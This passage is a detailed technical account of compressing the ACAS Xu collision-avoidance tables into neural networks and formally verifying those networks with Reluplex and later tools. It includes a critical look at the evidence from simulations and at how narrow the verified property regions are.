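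Northrop Grumman is working on ACAS Xu for the Triton, a large naval drone. EnvZone's *$20.3 Million Modification to Northrop Grumman Contract for Sense and Avoid System* (2024) describes the work as risk reduction and early integration, and Janes names ACSS as the partner for the drone's sense-and-avoid system. Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* reports on flights in 2025 in which a smaller prototype, running the related ACAS Xr, was carried on a TigerShark drone without weight or power problems. Small modern hardware can therefore run at least one member of the ACAS X family, although the ACAS Xr tables may differ in size from those of ACAS Xu.

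### Folding the table

In 2016, Julian and colleagues compared the neural network with a method they called origami compression, which finds repeated parts of the table and stores them once. The method splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and new advisories. For each horizontal situation, it finds the lowest score across all values of τ, the time until loss of vertical separation. It then subtracts that score from the others and stores it separately as an offset.

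After this step, many of the 25 tables look alike. Some are mirror images, because turning left with an intruder on the right is equivalent to turning right with an intruder on the left. If two tables differ by less than a chosen tolerance, the program keeps only one. Raising the tolerance reduces the number of tables but increases the number of errors.

The researchers then ran each version through 1.5 million simulated encounters:

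| Version | Size | States with a different best advisory | NMAC probability | Alert probability | Reversal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | – | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, 15 tables kept | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| Origami, 8 tables kept | 492.6 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 55.6% | 0.77% |
| Origami, 7 tables kept | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.3% | 0.68% |
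| Origami, 1 table kept | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 62.6% | 1.18% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.1% | 0.69% |

With eight tables, origami compression reproduces the original almost perfectly at a fifth of the size, and a lookup takes only about 30% longer. But the result is still four times the 120 MB target. Each table kept adds 45.7 MB, and the offsets and other data take up about 127 MB, so the method in this form could not reach 120 MB at any tolerance.

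The best advisory in the version with seven tables differs from the original's in 6% of states. Its NMAC probability is 16% lower than the original's because it alerts more often. A copy with errors can therefore score better than the original on one measure, because the errors shift the balance between safety and alerts.

### Other ways to approximate the scores

In 2018, Julian and colleagues also considered standard statistical methods. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it was hardly better than always predicting the average. Image compression methods such as JPEG2000 would save storage but not working memory, because the system would have to unpack the whole table before using it.

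Decision trees did better. A tree sorts states using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the intruder is closer than a certain distance, and stores an average score for each advisory at the end of each path. Trees of up to 100 MB still gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, and their typical score error was above 3.

The neural network was far smaller and more accurate. It has seven inputs, one for each state variable, six hidden layers of ReLU units, and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. The researchers had tried three to seven hidden layers and found little improvement beyond six. The network has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, about one for every thousand in the table. Training took four days on four graphics processors and went through the whole table 1,200 times. In the 2018 paper, the typical score error was 0.923, and the network's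 best advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states.

### Keeping the right advisory

During training, a loss function measures the network's error, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it. A network trained with the usual loss, squared error, approximates the scores well, but small errors can change the advisory when the two best scores are close. In the worked example of dynamic programming, the scores for climbing and doing nothing differed by only 0.0125.

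Suppose the table scores weak left at −1.0 and clear of conflict at −1.1, so weak left is best. Two networks approximate these scores:

| | Weak left | Clear of conflict | Advisory | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −1.0 | −1.1 | weak left | – |
| Network A | −1.1 | −1.0 | clear of conflict | 0.02 |
| Network B | −0.8 | −1.3 | weak left | 0.08 |

Network A has the smaller squared error but gives the wrong advisory. A loss function based only on the best advisory would avoid this, but the network would not learn the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores so that it can average them over uncertain positions and combine them across several intruders.

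Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss function. Let *e* be the network's score minus the table's score, and let *c* be a constant greater than 1. The loss is

- for the best advisory: 4*c* *e*² if *e* is negative, and *e*² otherwise
- for each other advisory: *c* *e*² if *e* is positive, and *e*² otherwise

The loss function penalises errors that bring the best advisory closer to the others more heavily than errors that move it further away. The factor of 4 compensates for the other advisories outnumbering the best one four to one. With an illustrative *c* = 5, network A has a loss of 20 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25. Both of network B's errors widen the gap between the best advisory and the others, so its loss is still 0.08, and training now favours B.

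The network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with ordinary squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. Its 6–10% error on turn advisories with the asymmetric loss was still several times the overall error of about 2%. The overall error is low because the correct advisory in most states is clear of conflict, which is easier to learn.

The asymmetric loss does little to preserve the order of the advisories below the best one. The network's two best advisories differed from the original table's in 23.8% of states, compared with 7.5% for origami compression with eight tables. These differences could matter when there are several intruders, or when another aircraft's message rules out the best advisory.

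### From one network to 45

The network is slower than the table because it does hundreds of thousands of multiplications, while a lookup only reads a few numbers from memory. In 2016, one evaluation of the network took 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a lookup. An optimised library for matrix calculations cut this to 0.077 milliseconds. Julian and colleagues later reported that the network took 50 times as long as the table.

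ACAS Xu issues an advisory once a second. Each advisory can require hundreds of evaluations, because the system may have to consider up to 30 intruders, each with several possible positions, and look ahead to estimate how long the advisory will last. These evaluations must run on processors slower than the ones the researchers used.

The researchers first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights. They removed 2% at a time and retrained the network after each step. After they had removed 60%, both the score error and the share of wrong advisories had doubled. At 80%, the advisories changed drastically. Networks for recognising images can lose 90% of their connections without harm, so the ACAS Xu network seems to have far fewer redundant connections. Removing 60% would not have made the network fast enough, partly because a pruned network needs extra bookkeeping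 to track which connections remain.

The researchers got better results by dividing the table by previous advisory and τ into 5 × 9 = 45 parts and training a small network on each. These networks have only five inputs: the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. For each state, the system runs only the network for that state's previous advisory and τ.

Each small network has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 adjustable numbers, roughly a fiftieth as many as the large network. Together, the 45 networks need about as much memory as the large network, but the system took 3% less time with them than with the table. Training was also faster, taking about two hours per network, or a day for all 45.

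A disadvantage of splitting on τ is that a network for one value cannot learn from the data for neighbouring values. Boniol and colleagues, who later compressed a version of the tables without loss, found that τ had little influence on the advisory compared with the other variables. They suggest that τ may not have been the best variable to split on.

### Removing a sudden jump in the scores

The first 45 networks performed worse than the table in simulation. One cause was a penalty in the table that stops the system from ending an alert too early. If the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on their present courses, the table lowers the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory.

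Most penalties in dynamic programming spread to neighbouring states, so the scores change gradually. This penalty does not spread, because once the system has chosen clear of conflict, that becomes the previous advisory and the penalty no longer applies. This creates a band of states with scores as low as −15 next to states with scores near zero. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can represent such a jump only with a very steep slope. The network trained on these scores made large errors inside the band and elsewhere.

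Their solution was to remove the penalty from the training data and add it back to the network's output in flight. For this, the system needs the distance at the closest point if both aircraft fly straight on. With the intruder at distance ρ, bearing θ and relative heading ψ, its velocity relative to the ownship is

*dx* = *v*ᵢₙₜ cos ψ − *v*ₒwₙ and *dy* = *v*ᵢₙₜ sin ψ

The time to the closest point is

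*t* = −ρ (cos θ *dx* + sin θ *dy*) / (*dx*² + *dy*²)

and the distance at that time is

*d* = √[(ρ cos θ + *t* *dx*)² + (ρ sin θ + *t* *dy*)²]

Suppose the intruder is 20,000 ft straight ahead and flying at a right angle to the ownship's course, with both aircraft at 500 ft per second. They will be closest in 20 seconds, when they are about 14,100 ft apart, so the penalty does not apply. If the intruder is flying straight towards the ownship instead, the distance at the closest point is zero and the penalty applies.

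Without the jump, the networks fitted the scores better everywhere, including at close range.

### Training with online costs

The system also adds online costs to the scores before it chooses an advisory. After a strong turn, one cost lowers the scores of weak turns and "clear of conflict" so that the strong turn does not end too soon. When the researchers applied these costs, the table's advisories changed as intended, but the networks' advisories changed much less.

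The asymmetric loss caused this by encouraging the network to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the others. If the best advisory leads by 0.2 in the table and 0.5 in the network, an online cost of 0.3 on that advisory changes the table's choice but not the network's.

The researchers corrected this by adding the online costs to the scores before identifying the best advisory in the loss function. The networks still learned the original scores, but the loss was now designed to preserve the advisory that the complete system would issue. Because this training depends on one set of online costs, engineers may need to retrain the networks if they later change those costs.

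In the corrected design, the system adds the penalty and the online costs to a network's output before it decides, so a proof about the network alone would leave out both.

### Whether the networks are better than the table

For the final comparison, Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters. They used an updated table because the original too often issued split advisories, in which it signaled that the aircraft was clear of conflict and then had to alert again.

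| Version | NMAC probability | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Penalty removed from training | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Trained with online costs as well | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first 45 networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table, and the final ones had 1.4% fewer. The final networks also gave fewer alerts and split advisories, but 16% more reversals.

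In 2016, Julian and colleagues wrote that the network "surpasses the original table" on the measures and encounters they used, and the 2018 paper makes a similar claim. The final figures for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are weak evidence for this claim. If every encounter counted equally, 10 million encounters would give 1,472 NMACs with the table and 1,451 with the networks. That is a difference of 21, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 54 between two independent sets of encounters.

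Running both systems on the same encounters makes the comparison more precise. Even so, a difference of 21 would be statistically significant only if the two systems had different outcomes in fewer than about 115 encounters. The paper does not report this number or any error intervals. The 2016 simulations also weighted each encounter by how likely it is in real traffic, and unequal weights usually increase the uncertainty.

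By the same simple count, the increase in NMACs with the first 45 networks is too large to be chance. The 2016 result is less clear. The network reduced the NMAC probability by 18%, or about 41 fewer NMACs in 1.5 million encounters if all are weighted equally. This is about twice the typical chance difference between independent samples, before accounting for the encounter weights.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the network being continuous. When a state falls between grid points, their version of the table uses the scores at the nearest one, so the advisory can change abruptly or come late, while the network transitions smoothly between points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC.

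This is plausible, but taking a weighted average of the table's scores at the surrounding grid points might give the same benefit without a network. Neither paper compares the network with a table read this way, or with the full table from before the 180-fold reduction. Some of the roughness that the network smooths out may come from that reduction.

Julian and colleagues acknowledged another limit, which is that their encounters concentrate on near misses, where an earlier alert is often useful. An earlier alert may be a nuisance in ordinary traffic, so they called for tests on a broader range of encounters. Neither paper separates unresolved NMACs from those the system induces, so the networks could have caused some that the table would have avoided.

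There is even less evidence on how the networks handle several intruders. In a single example from the 2018 paper, ten simulated aircraft started at random positions, followed the networks' advisories for 80 seconds and stayed at least 5,564 ft apart.

### The released networks

The 2018 paper describes networks with 45 units per layer, but the released networks that researchers now use have 50. Each released network has 13,305 parameters, compared with 10,850 in the smaller design, and the full set of 45 networks has about 599,000. The paper's simulation results therefore may not apply exactly to the released networks.

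Boniol and colleagues compared five of the released networks, one for each previous advisory, with their own ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn. This is much worse than the 90–94% that the single large network achieved in 2016, but the tables are a different and larger version, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the tables rather than errors in training.

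Neither agreement rates nor simulations can rule out a dangerous advisory in an untested state. In 2018, Julian and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that no certified safety-critical avionics had yet used a neural network. They suggested proving properties of the networks with Reluplex, an algorithm developed for ReLU networks.

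## Reluplex and the ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex is an algorithm that either proves a property of a ReLU network or finds a counterexample. Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced it in *Reluplex* (2017), the first formal study of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. (Guy Katz is not the Katz of the 2025 overview *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.) The Stanford team included Julian and Kochenderfer, who had helped develop the networks. Intel Labs sponsored the research, according to a post by a member of its group, *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017).

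Earlier tools could handle networks with up to about 20 hidden units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300.

### Linear equations with switches

For any fixed pattern of on and off units, a ReLU network is a system of linear equations. If *b* is the weighted sum in a hidden unit and *f* is the unit's output, one of two linear rules applies:

- if the unit is on, *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*
- if the unit is off, *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0

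To prove a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. For example, if the property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" (COC) in a certain region, the program combines the network's equations with the limits of the region and the condition that COC has the best score. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

Standard methods quickly solve the equations and inequalities for a single pattern of on and off units, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

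Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their argument turns a known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

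1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

The result is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds the results for all *n* clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total *n*. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in this proof and repaired them. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so the proof needs a way to force each input *x* to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues required

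max(0, ε − *x*) + max(0, *x* − 1 + ε)

to be between 0 and a small number ε, but *x* = 0.5 gives 0 and passes the test. Sälzer and Lange instead require

max(0, ½ − *x*) + max(0, *x* − ½) − ½

to be zero, which happens only at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. They also corrected the claim that solutions are quick to check. The original proof checked the input itself, which might have too many digits, whereas theirs checks the pattern of on and off units.

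*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. But these are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by putting off the choice between on and off:

1. It ignores the ReLU rules and looks for values that satisfy the linear equations and limits. For this it uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm that adjusts variables step by step until all are within their limits or it is clear that this is impossible.
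2. It looks for a unit whose output *f* differs from max(0, *b*) and repairs it by changing *f* or *b*. The repair may push another variable outside its limits, so the program returns to the simplex method.
3. As it goes, it calculates tighter limits for the variables. If *b* can no longer be negative, for example, the unit must be on, and its rule becomes an ordinary equation.
4. If it has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and works on each separately.

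When a case leads to a contradiction, the program finds which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the program can abandon the last three at once.

### A network with two units

The two-unit network that computes the vertical distance between two aircraft is small enough to work through by hand. Its input *d* is the altitude difference in hundreds of feet, and its equations are

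*b*₁ = *d*, *b*₂ = −*d* and *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂

Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Katz and colleagues use the same question and equations as their example. All variables start at zero, and each row of the table shows one correction.

| Step | *d* | *b*₁ | *f*₁ | *b*₂ | *f*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: *y* is too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
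| Raise *y* to 0.5, and *f*₁ to match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the first unit by raising *b*₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore *b*₁ = *d* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore *b*₂ = −*d* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, every equation and both ReLU rules hold, so the answer is yes, with *d* = 0.5, and the program found it without having to split.

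Now suppose the question is whether an input between −1 and 1 can give an output of at least 1.5. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so these limits alone allow *y* to be as high as 2. Without the ReLU rules, the simplex method finds a false solution with *d* = 0 and both units at 0.75. Repairing one unit then breaks the other, so the program eventually splits on the first unit:

- If it is on, *d* ≥ 0. Then *b*₂ cannot be positive, so *f*₂ = 0 and *y* = *d*, which is at most 1.
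- If it is off, *d* ≤ 0 and *f*₁ = 0. Then *y* = −*d*, which is also at most 1.

Both cases contradict *y* ≥ 1.5, which proves that the output never reaches 1.5. Splitting on one unit also determined whether the other was active, so there were two cases to check instead of four.

The same effect makes the ACAS Xu networks manageable. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the units, the tighter limits determined the state of all the others.

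"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi, the best of the other solvers, answered three and ran out of time whenever it had to split the problem into cases.

For speed, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct answers, so their "proved" results are strong evidence rather than strict mathematical proofs.

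### The ten properties

The researchers wrote ten properties and checked each on between one and 45 networks. The lowest of a network's scores is the best. The last column gives the total computing time, excluding runs that timed out.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower: the COC score is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 |
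| 2 | Same region: COC is not the worst advisory | 36 | proved on 1, false on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and flying towards the ownship: not COC | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: not COC | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
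| 7 | Vertical separation large (τ = 100 seconds): no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | Vertical separation large, previous advisory weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | false | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left: COC | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Property 2 applies only to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn. Properties 3 and 4 exclude the three networks for which the previous advisory was COC and τ is at least 60 seconds, presumably because COC can be the right advisory in those cases.

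Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks in total. They proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing time, but later tools are much faster.

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error, because the network's advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

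They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable. They attribute the failures to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. This explains why COC is not the best advisory, but not why it scores worse than every other advisory, including a turn in the opposite direction. The table's penalty for ending an alert too early may be part of the reason, since it affects only COC.

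### What the regions contain

The descriptions of the properties sound broader than the regions they cover. Property 3 applies to the following inputs:

- distance: 1,500 to 1,800 ft
- bearing: within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead
- relative heading: at least 3.10 radians (between 177.6° and 180°)
- ownship speed: at least 980 ft per second (about 580 knots)
- intruder speed: at least 960 ft per second (about 570 knots)

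The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft to the side. If the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, an NMAC is unavoidable. If τ is five seconds or more, they pass before losing vertical separation. In both cases, the property tests whether the network alerts where the researchers expect, but the alert makes little difference to safety.

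Property 5 covers an intruder 250 to 400 ft away and 11° to 23° to the left when τ is zero. That distance is within the 500 ft that defines an NMAC, and no vertical separation remains, so the NMAC has already begun.

Property 6 is that the network advises COC if the intruder is far enough away. It covers intruders at least 12,000 ft away, but only those at least 40° off straight ahead whose heading is within 0.3° of exactly opposite to the ownship's. On straight courses, such an intruder is either already behind the ownship or will pass at least 7,700 ft to the side.

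Properties 1 and 2 cover all bearings and headings, but only at distances above 55,947 ft. They also require the ownship to fly at 1,145 ft per second or more, which is faster than sound, and the intruder at no more than 36 knots.

Property 7 is the exception. Its region appears to be the network's whole input range, with distances up to 60,760 ft, all angles, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Measured against this range, the regions have the following sizes:

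| Property | Share of the input range |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.02% |
| 3, 5 and 9 | less than one part in 30 million each |
| 4 | zero, because the relative heading is exactly 0° |
| 6 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 100% (timed out) |
| 8 | 0.11% (false) |
| 10 | 0.003% |

Even for the best-covered network, the one for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, the proved regions add up to at most 0.07% of the range by volume. Volume is a crude measure because it counts rare situations as much as common ones. But the gaps include ordinary encounters. For example, none of the proofs covers an intruder that crosses the ownship's path at a right angle from less than 55,000 ft away.

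### Where the properties came from

Katz and colleagues sorted the properties into three categories: no unnecessary turns, no inconsistent advisories within a region, and no strong turns when τ is high. They mapped one network's advisories in a head-on encounter at a finite set of inputs. Each advisory covers a distinct area of the map, and they used Reluplex to look for exceptions between the sampled points.

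The Reluplex paper does not derive the properties from a safety requirement or an aviation standard, and RTCA did not publish the ACAS Xu standard until 2020. Some of the limits look arbitrary. For example, the distance in properties 1 and 2 is 55,947.691 ft, which is more likely to be a converted value than a distance chosen for safety.

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe obtaining a specification as "a key challenge". One option is to write properties by hand for each system, but someone must know what the system should do in each region. For ACAS Xu, the table is the obvious reference, but a network that copies it perfectly will also break any property that the table breaks.

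### Small changes to the input

Some properties, such as local robustness, make sense for any network. A network is δ-locally robust at an input if changing each input variable by at most δ does not change the advisory.

Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points with five values of δ, from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points, the advisory stayed the same for every δ. At the other two, it stayed the same up to δ = 0.025, but Reluplex found an input change within δ = 0.05 that altered it. The 25 checks took about nine hours in total.

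The paper does not state the units of δ. The inputs are presumably scaled, since 0.1 ft and 0.1 radians are very different errors. If each variable's full range is scaled to 1, δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 6,000 ft in distance and 36° in each angle.

A network can fail a local robustness test without being faulty, because even a perfect network has to switch advisories at the boundary between two of them. The follow-up paper therefore suggests a different test, in which no score may change by ε or more. With δ = 0.018, three of five points passed at ε = 0.01, four at 0.02 and all five at 0.03. The slowest check took 10.6 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five.

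Both tests cover only inputs near chosen points. Global robustness would require every pair of nearby inputs to have similar scores. To check this, Reluplex must compare two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and it cannot limit the search to a small region. In 2017, it could do this only for networks with a few dozen units. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the algorithm to convolutional networks, the type often used for images.

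### Networks for small drones

In 2020, Irfan, Julian and colleagues used the table itself as the specification. Their paper, *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, studies the horizontal table of an early ACAS sXu prototype. The table has 121 million states and takes up about 2 GB, similar in size to the 2016 ACAS Xu table.

The researchers compressed the table into 50 networks, one for each pair of previous advisory and τ. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 units, or 150 hidden units in total, half as many as an ACAS Xu network. Together the networks take up 792 kB, and their best advisory matches the table's in 94.4% of states.

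Irfan and colleagues derived the properties from the table instead of writing them by hand. They grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes. The network should give that advisory everywhere in a box, including between the grid points. They checked this with Marabou, a newer verification tool. If Marabou found a counterexample, the program cut the box into smaller pieces and checked each one, down to a minimum size. The result for each box is the share of its volume in which the network provably gives the right advisory.

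A typical network had about 71,000 boxes, so the researchers checked a random sample of about 1%, which came to 36,375 boxes across all the networks they tested. They left out the five networks for τ = 101 seconds, where the table always advises COC. The median check took three seconds.

The proved share was 99.66% for the median network, above 95% for 41 of the 45 networks, and 67% for the worst. Every network had counterexamples. These shares slightly understate the agreement, because a piece of the minimum size counts as a failure even if only one point in it is wrong.

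However, the boxes leave out the gaps between regions with different advisories, where a network is most likely to be wrong. This may also be why the shares are higher than the 94.4% agreement at the grid points. Large boxes far from any boundary probably make up most of the volume.

Irfan and colleagues then asked whether the remaining errors could lead to an NMAC. They divided the space of relative positions and headings into small cells and computed, second by second, which cells the aircraft could reach if the drone followed the networks' advisories. They did the same for the table. Their first attempt, with 6.9 million cells, was inconclusive, but with 34.6 million cells they proved that no NMAC could happen.

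The table below gives the horizontal distance the analysis could guarantee at the moment of danger. A distance of at least 500 ft rules out an NMAC. The turn-rate error is how far each aircraft's turn rate may differ from the assumed rate.

| Turn-rate error | Any starting altitude: table | Any starting altitude: networks | Same altitude: table | Same altitude: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 781 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
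| 0.1°/s | 410 ft | 819 ft | 1,789 ft | 2,545 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 280 ft | 475 ft | 1,778 ft | 2,438 ft |
| 0.3°/s | – | – | 541 ft | 993 ft |
| 0.5°/s | – | – | 460 ft | 820 ft |

In these tests, the networks were provably safe whenever the table was. The method overestimates which cells the aircraft can reach, so the true minimum distance may be larger than the guaranteed one, and by a different amount for the table than for the networks. The results therefore don't show that the networks keep aircraft further apart than the table does, or that an NMAC can happen when the guaranteed distance is below 500 ft.

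The proof also depends on narrow assumptions. The drone always flies at 110 knots and the intruder at 84 knots, and the drone follows each advisory immediately. With no turn-rate error, the intruder flies straight. If the intruder may start at any altitude, the proof fails with an error of just 0.2°/s. The paper also gives the rate of strong turns as 3.0°/s in the text but 3.5°/s in the model of the aircraft's motion. If the researchers used the higher rate, the proof applies to a drone that turns faster than the advisory specifies.

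## The 45 networks as a benchmark for verification tools

After the Reluplex study, researchers could test a new verification tool on the same 45 public networks and ten properties, and compare its running time with that of Reluplex. The networks are small enough to analyse on a desktop computer, but the original checks took about ten days of computing time. Most later work extends the original 171 checks to 186 by applying properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks.

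### Intervals and symbolic bounds

Reluplex searches for an exact solution to the network's equations. Many later tools instead calculate bounds on the network's outputs. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. If every output in the final range satisfies the property, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the calculated range may be wider than the true one.

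For the two-unit network max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. It bounds each unit separately, but both units depend on the same *x* and cannot both output 1. Splitting the input range at zero gives the true range, because one unit outputs 0 in each half.

ReluVal, a tool from 2018, needs fewer splits because it keeps a formula for each unit as well as a range. Suppose a network computes max(0, *x* + 2) − max(0, *x* + 1) for the same inputs. The units have ranges of 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives −1 to 3 for the difference. But both units are on for all these inputs, so the formulas give (*x* + 2) − (*x* + 1) = 1 exactly.

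The formulas become inexact when a unit can be either on or off. If the resulting bounds are too wide, ReluVal cuts the input region in half and tries again on each half. This suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. Cutting each input range into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes. Doing the same for an image with 150,528 input values would give 10^150,528 boxes.

### Star sets

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that tracks a whole set of inputs through the network. It represents the set as a star, which contains every point reached by adding multiples of fixed directions to a centre point, with linear limits on the multiples. The weighted sums in a layer change only the centre and the directions, so this step is fast. A ReLU unit splits the star in two if the unit's input is positive for some points in the star and negative for others.

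In the two-unit network, the inputs to the units are (*x*, −*x*). The ReLU step splits this set at *x* = 0 into two pieces, (*x*, 0) for positive *x* and (0, −*x*) for negative *x*. Each piece gives outputs from 0 to 1. The exact method tracks which inputs led to each piece, so it can list every counterexample. If the property is that the output stays below 0.8, the counterexamples are all *x* from 0.8 to 1 and from −1 to −0.8.

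The number of pieces can grow very quickly in a large network. NNV therefore has an approximate version that encloses the pieces in one larger star, which is faster but may be inconclusive. The tool nnenum also uses star sets, with both coarse enclosures and exact sets, and can prove or disprove any property of a ReLU network given enough time.

Tran and colleagues ran several methods on the same desktop computer, using four processor cores. The table gives the total time for each property on all 45 networks.

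| Method | Property 3: time | Property 3: networks settled | Property 4: time | Property 4: networks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 7.9 hours | 45 | 3.3 hours | 45 |
| Marabou | 5.4 hours | 45 | 2.4 hours | 45 |
| NNV, exact stars | 23 minutes | 45 | 7.8 minutes | 45 |
| ReluVal | 6.9 minutes | 45 | 27 seconds | 45 |
| NNV, approximate stars | 52 seconds | 29 | 19 seconds | 32 |
| Zonotopes (a simpler enclosure) | 3 seconds | 2 | 5 seconds | 1 |

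ReluVal was about 70 times as fast as Reluplex on property 3 and 440 times as fast on property 4. But splitting a problem does not always save time. Marabou also has a divide-and-conquer mode, which took 31 hours on property 3.

### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

The tool α,β-CROWN encloses the output of each ReLU unit between straight lines. For example, if the unit's weighted sum *z* is between −1 and 1, its output is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2 or below the line *az*, for any slope *a* from 0 to 1.

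In the two-unit network, the upper lines add up to

(*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

so the output never exceeds 1. The lower bound depends on the slopes. With slopes of 1 and 0, the lower line is *x*, which goes down to −1. With equal slopes the two lines cancel, and the lower bound is 0. The program adjusts the slopes automatically to get the tightest bounds it can. Here it finds the true range of 0 to 1 without splitting, whereas Reluplex had to split to prove that the output never reaches 1.5.

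The lines are still an approximation. At *x* = 0 they allow an output as high as 1, although the true output is 0. In a deep network, such gaps can widen the bounds in every later layer. If the final bounds are too wide, the program divides the problem, either by cutting the input region or by treating a unit as on in one part and off in the other. It calculates new bounds for each part, drops the parts where the new bounds prove the property, and divides the rest again. This method is called branch and bound. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once.

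### The annual competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

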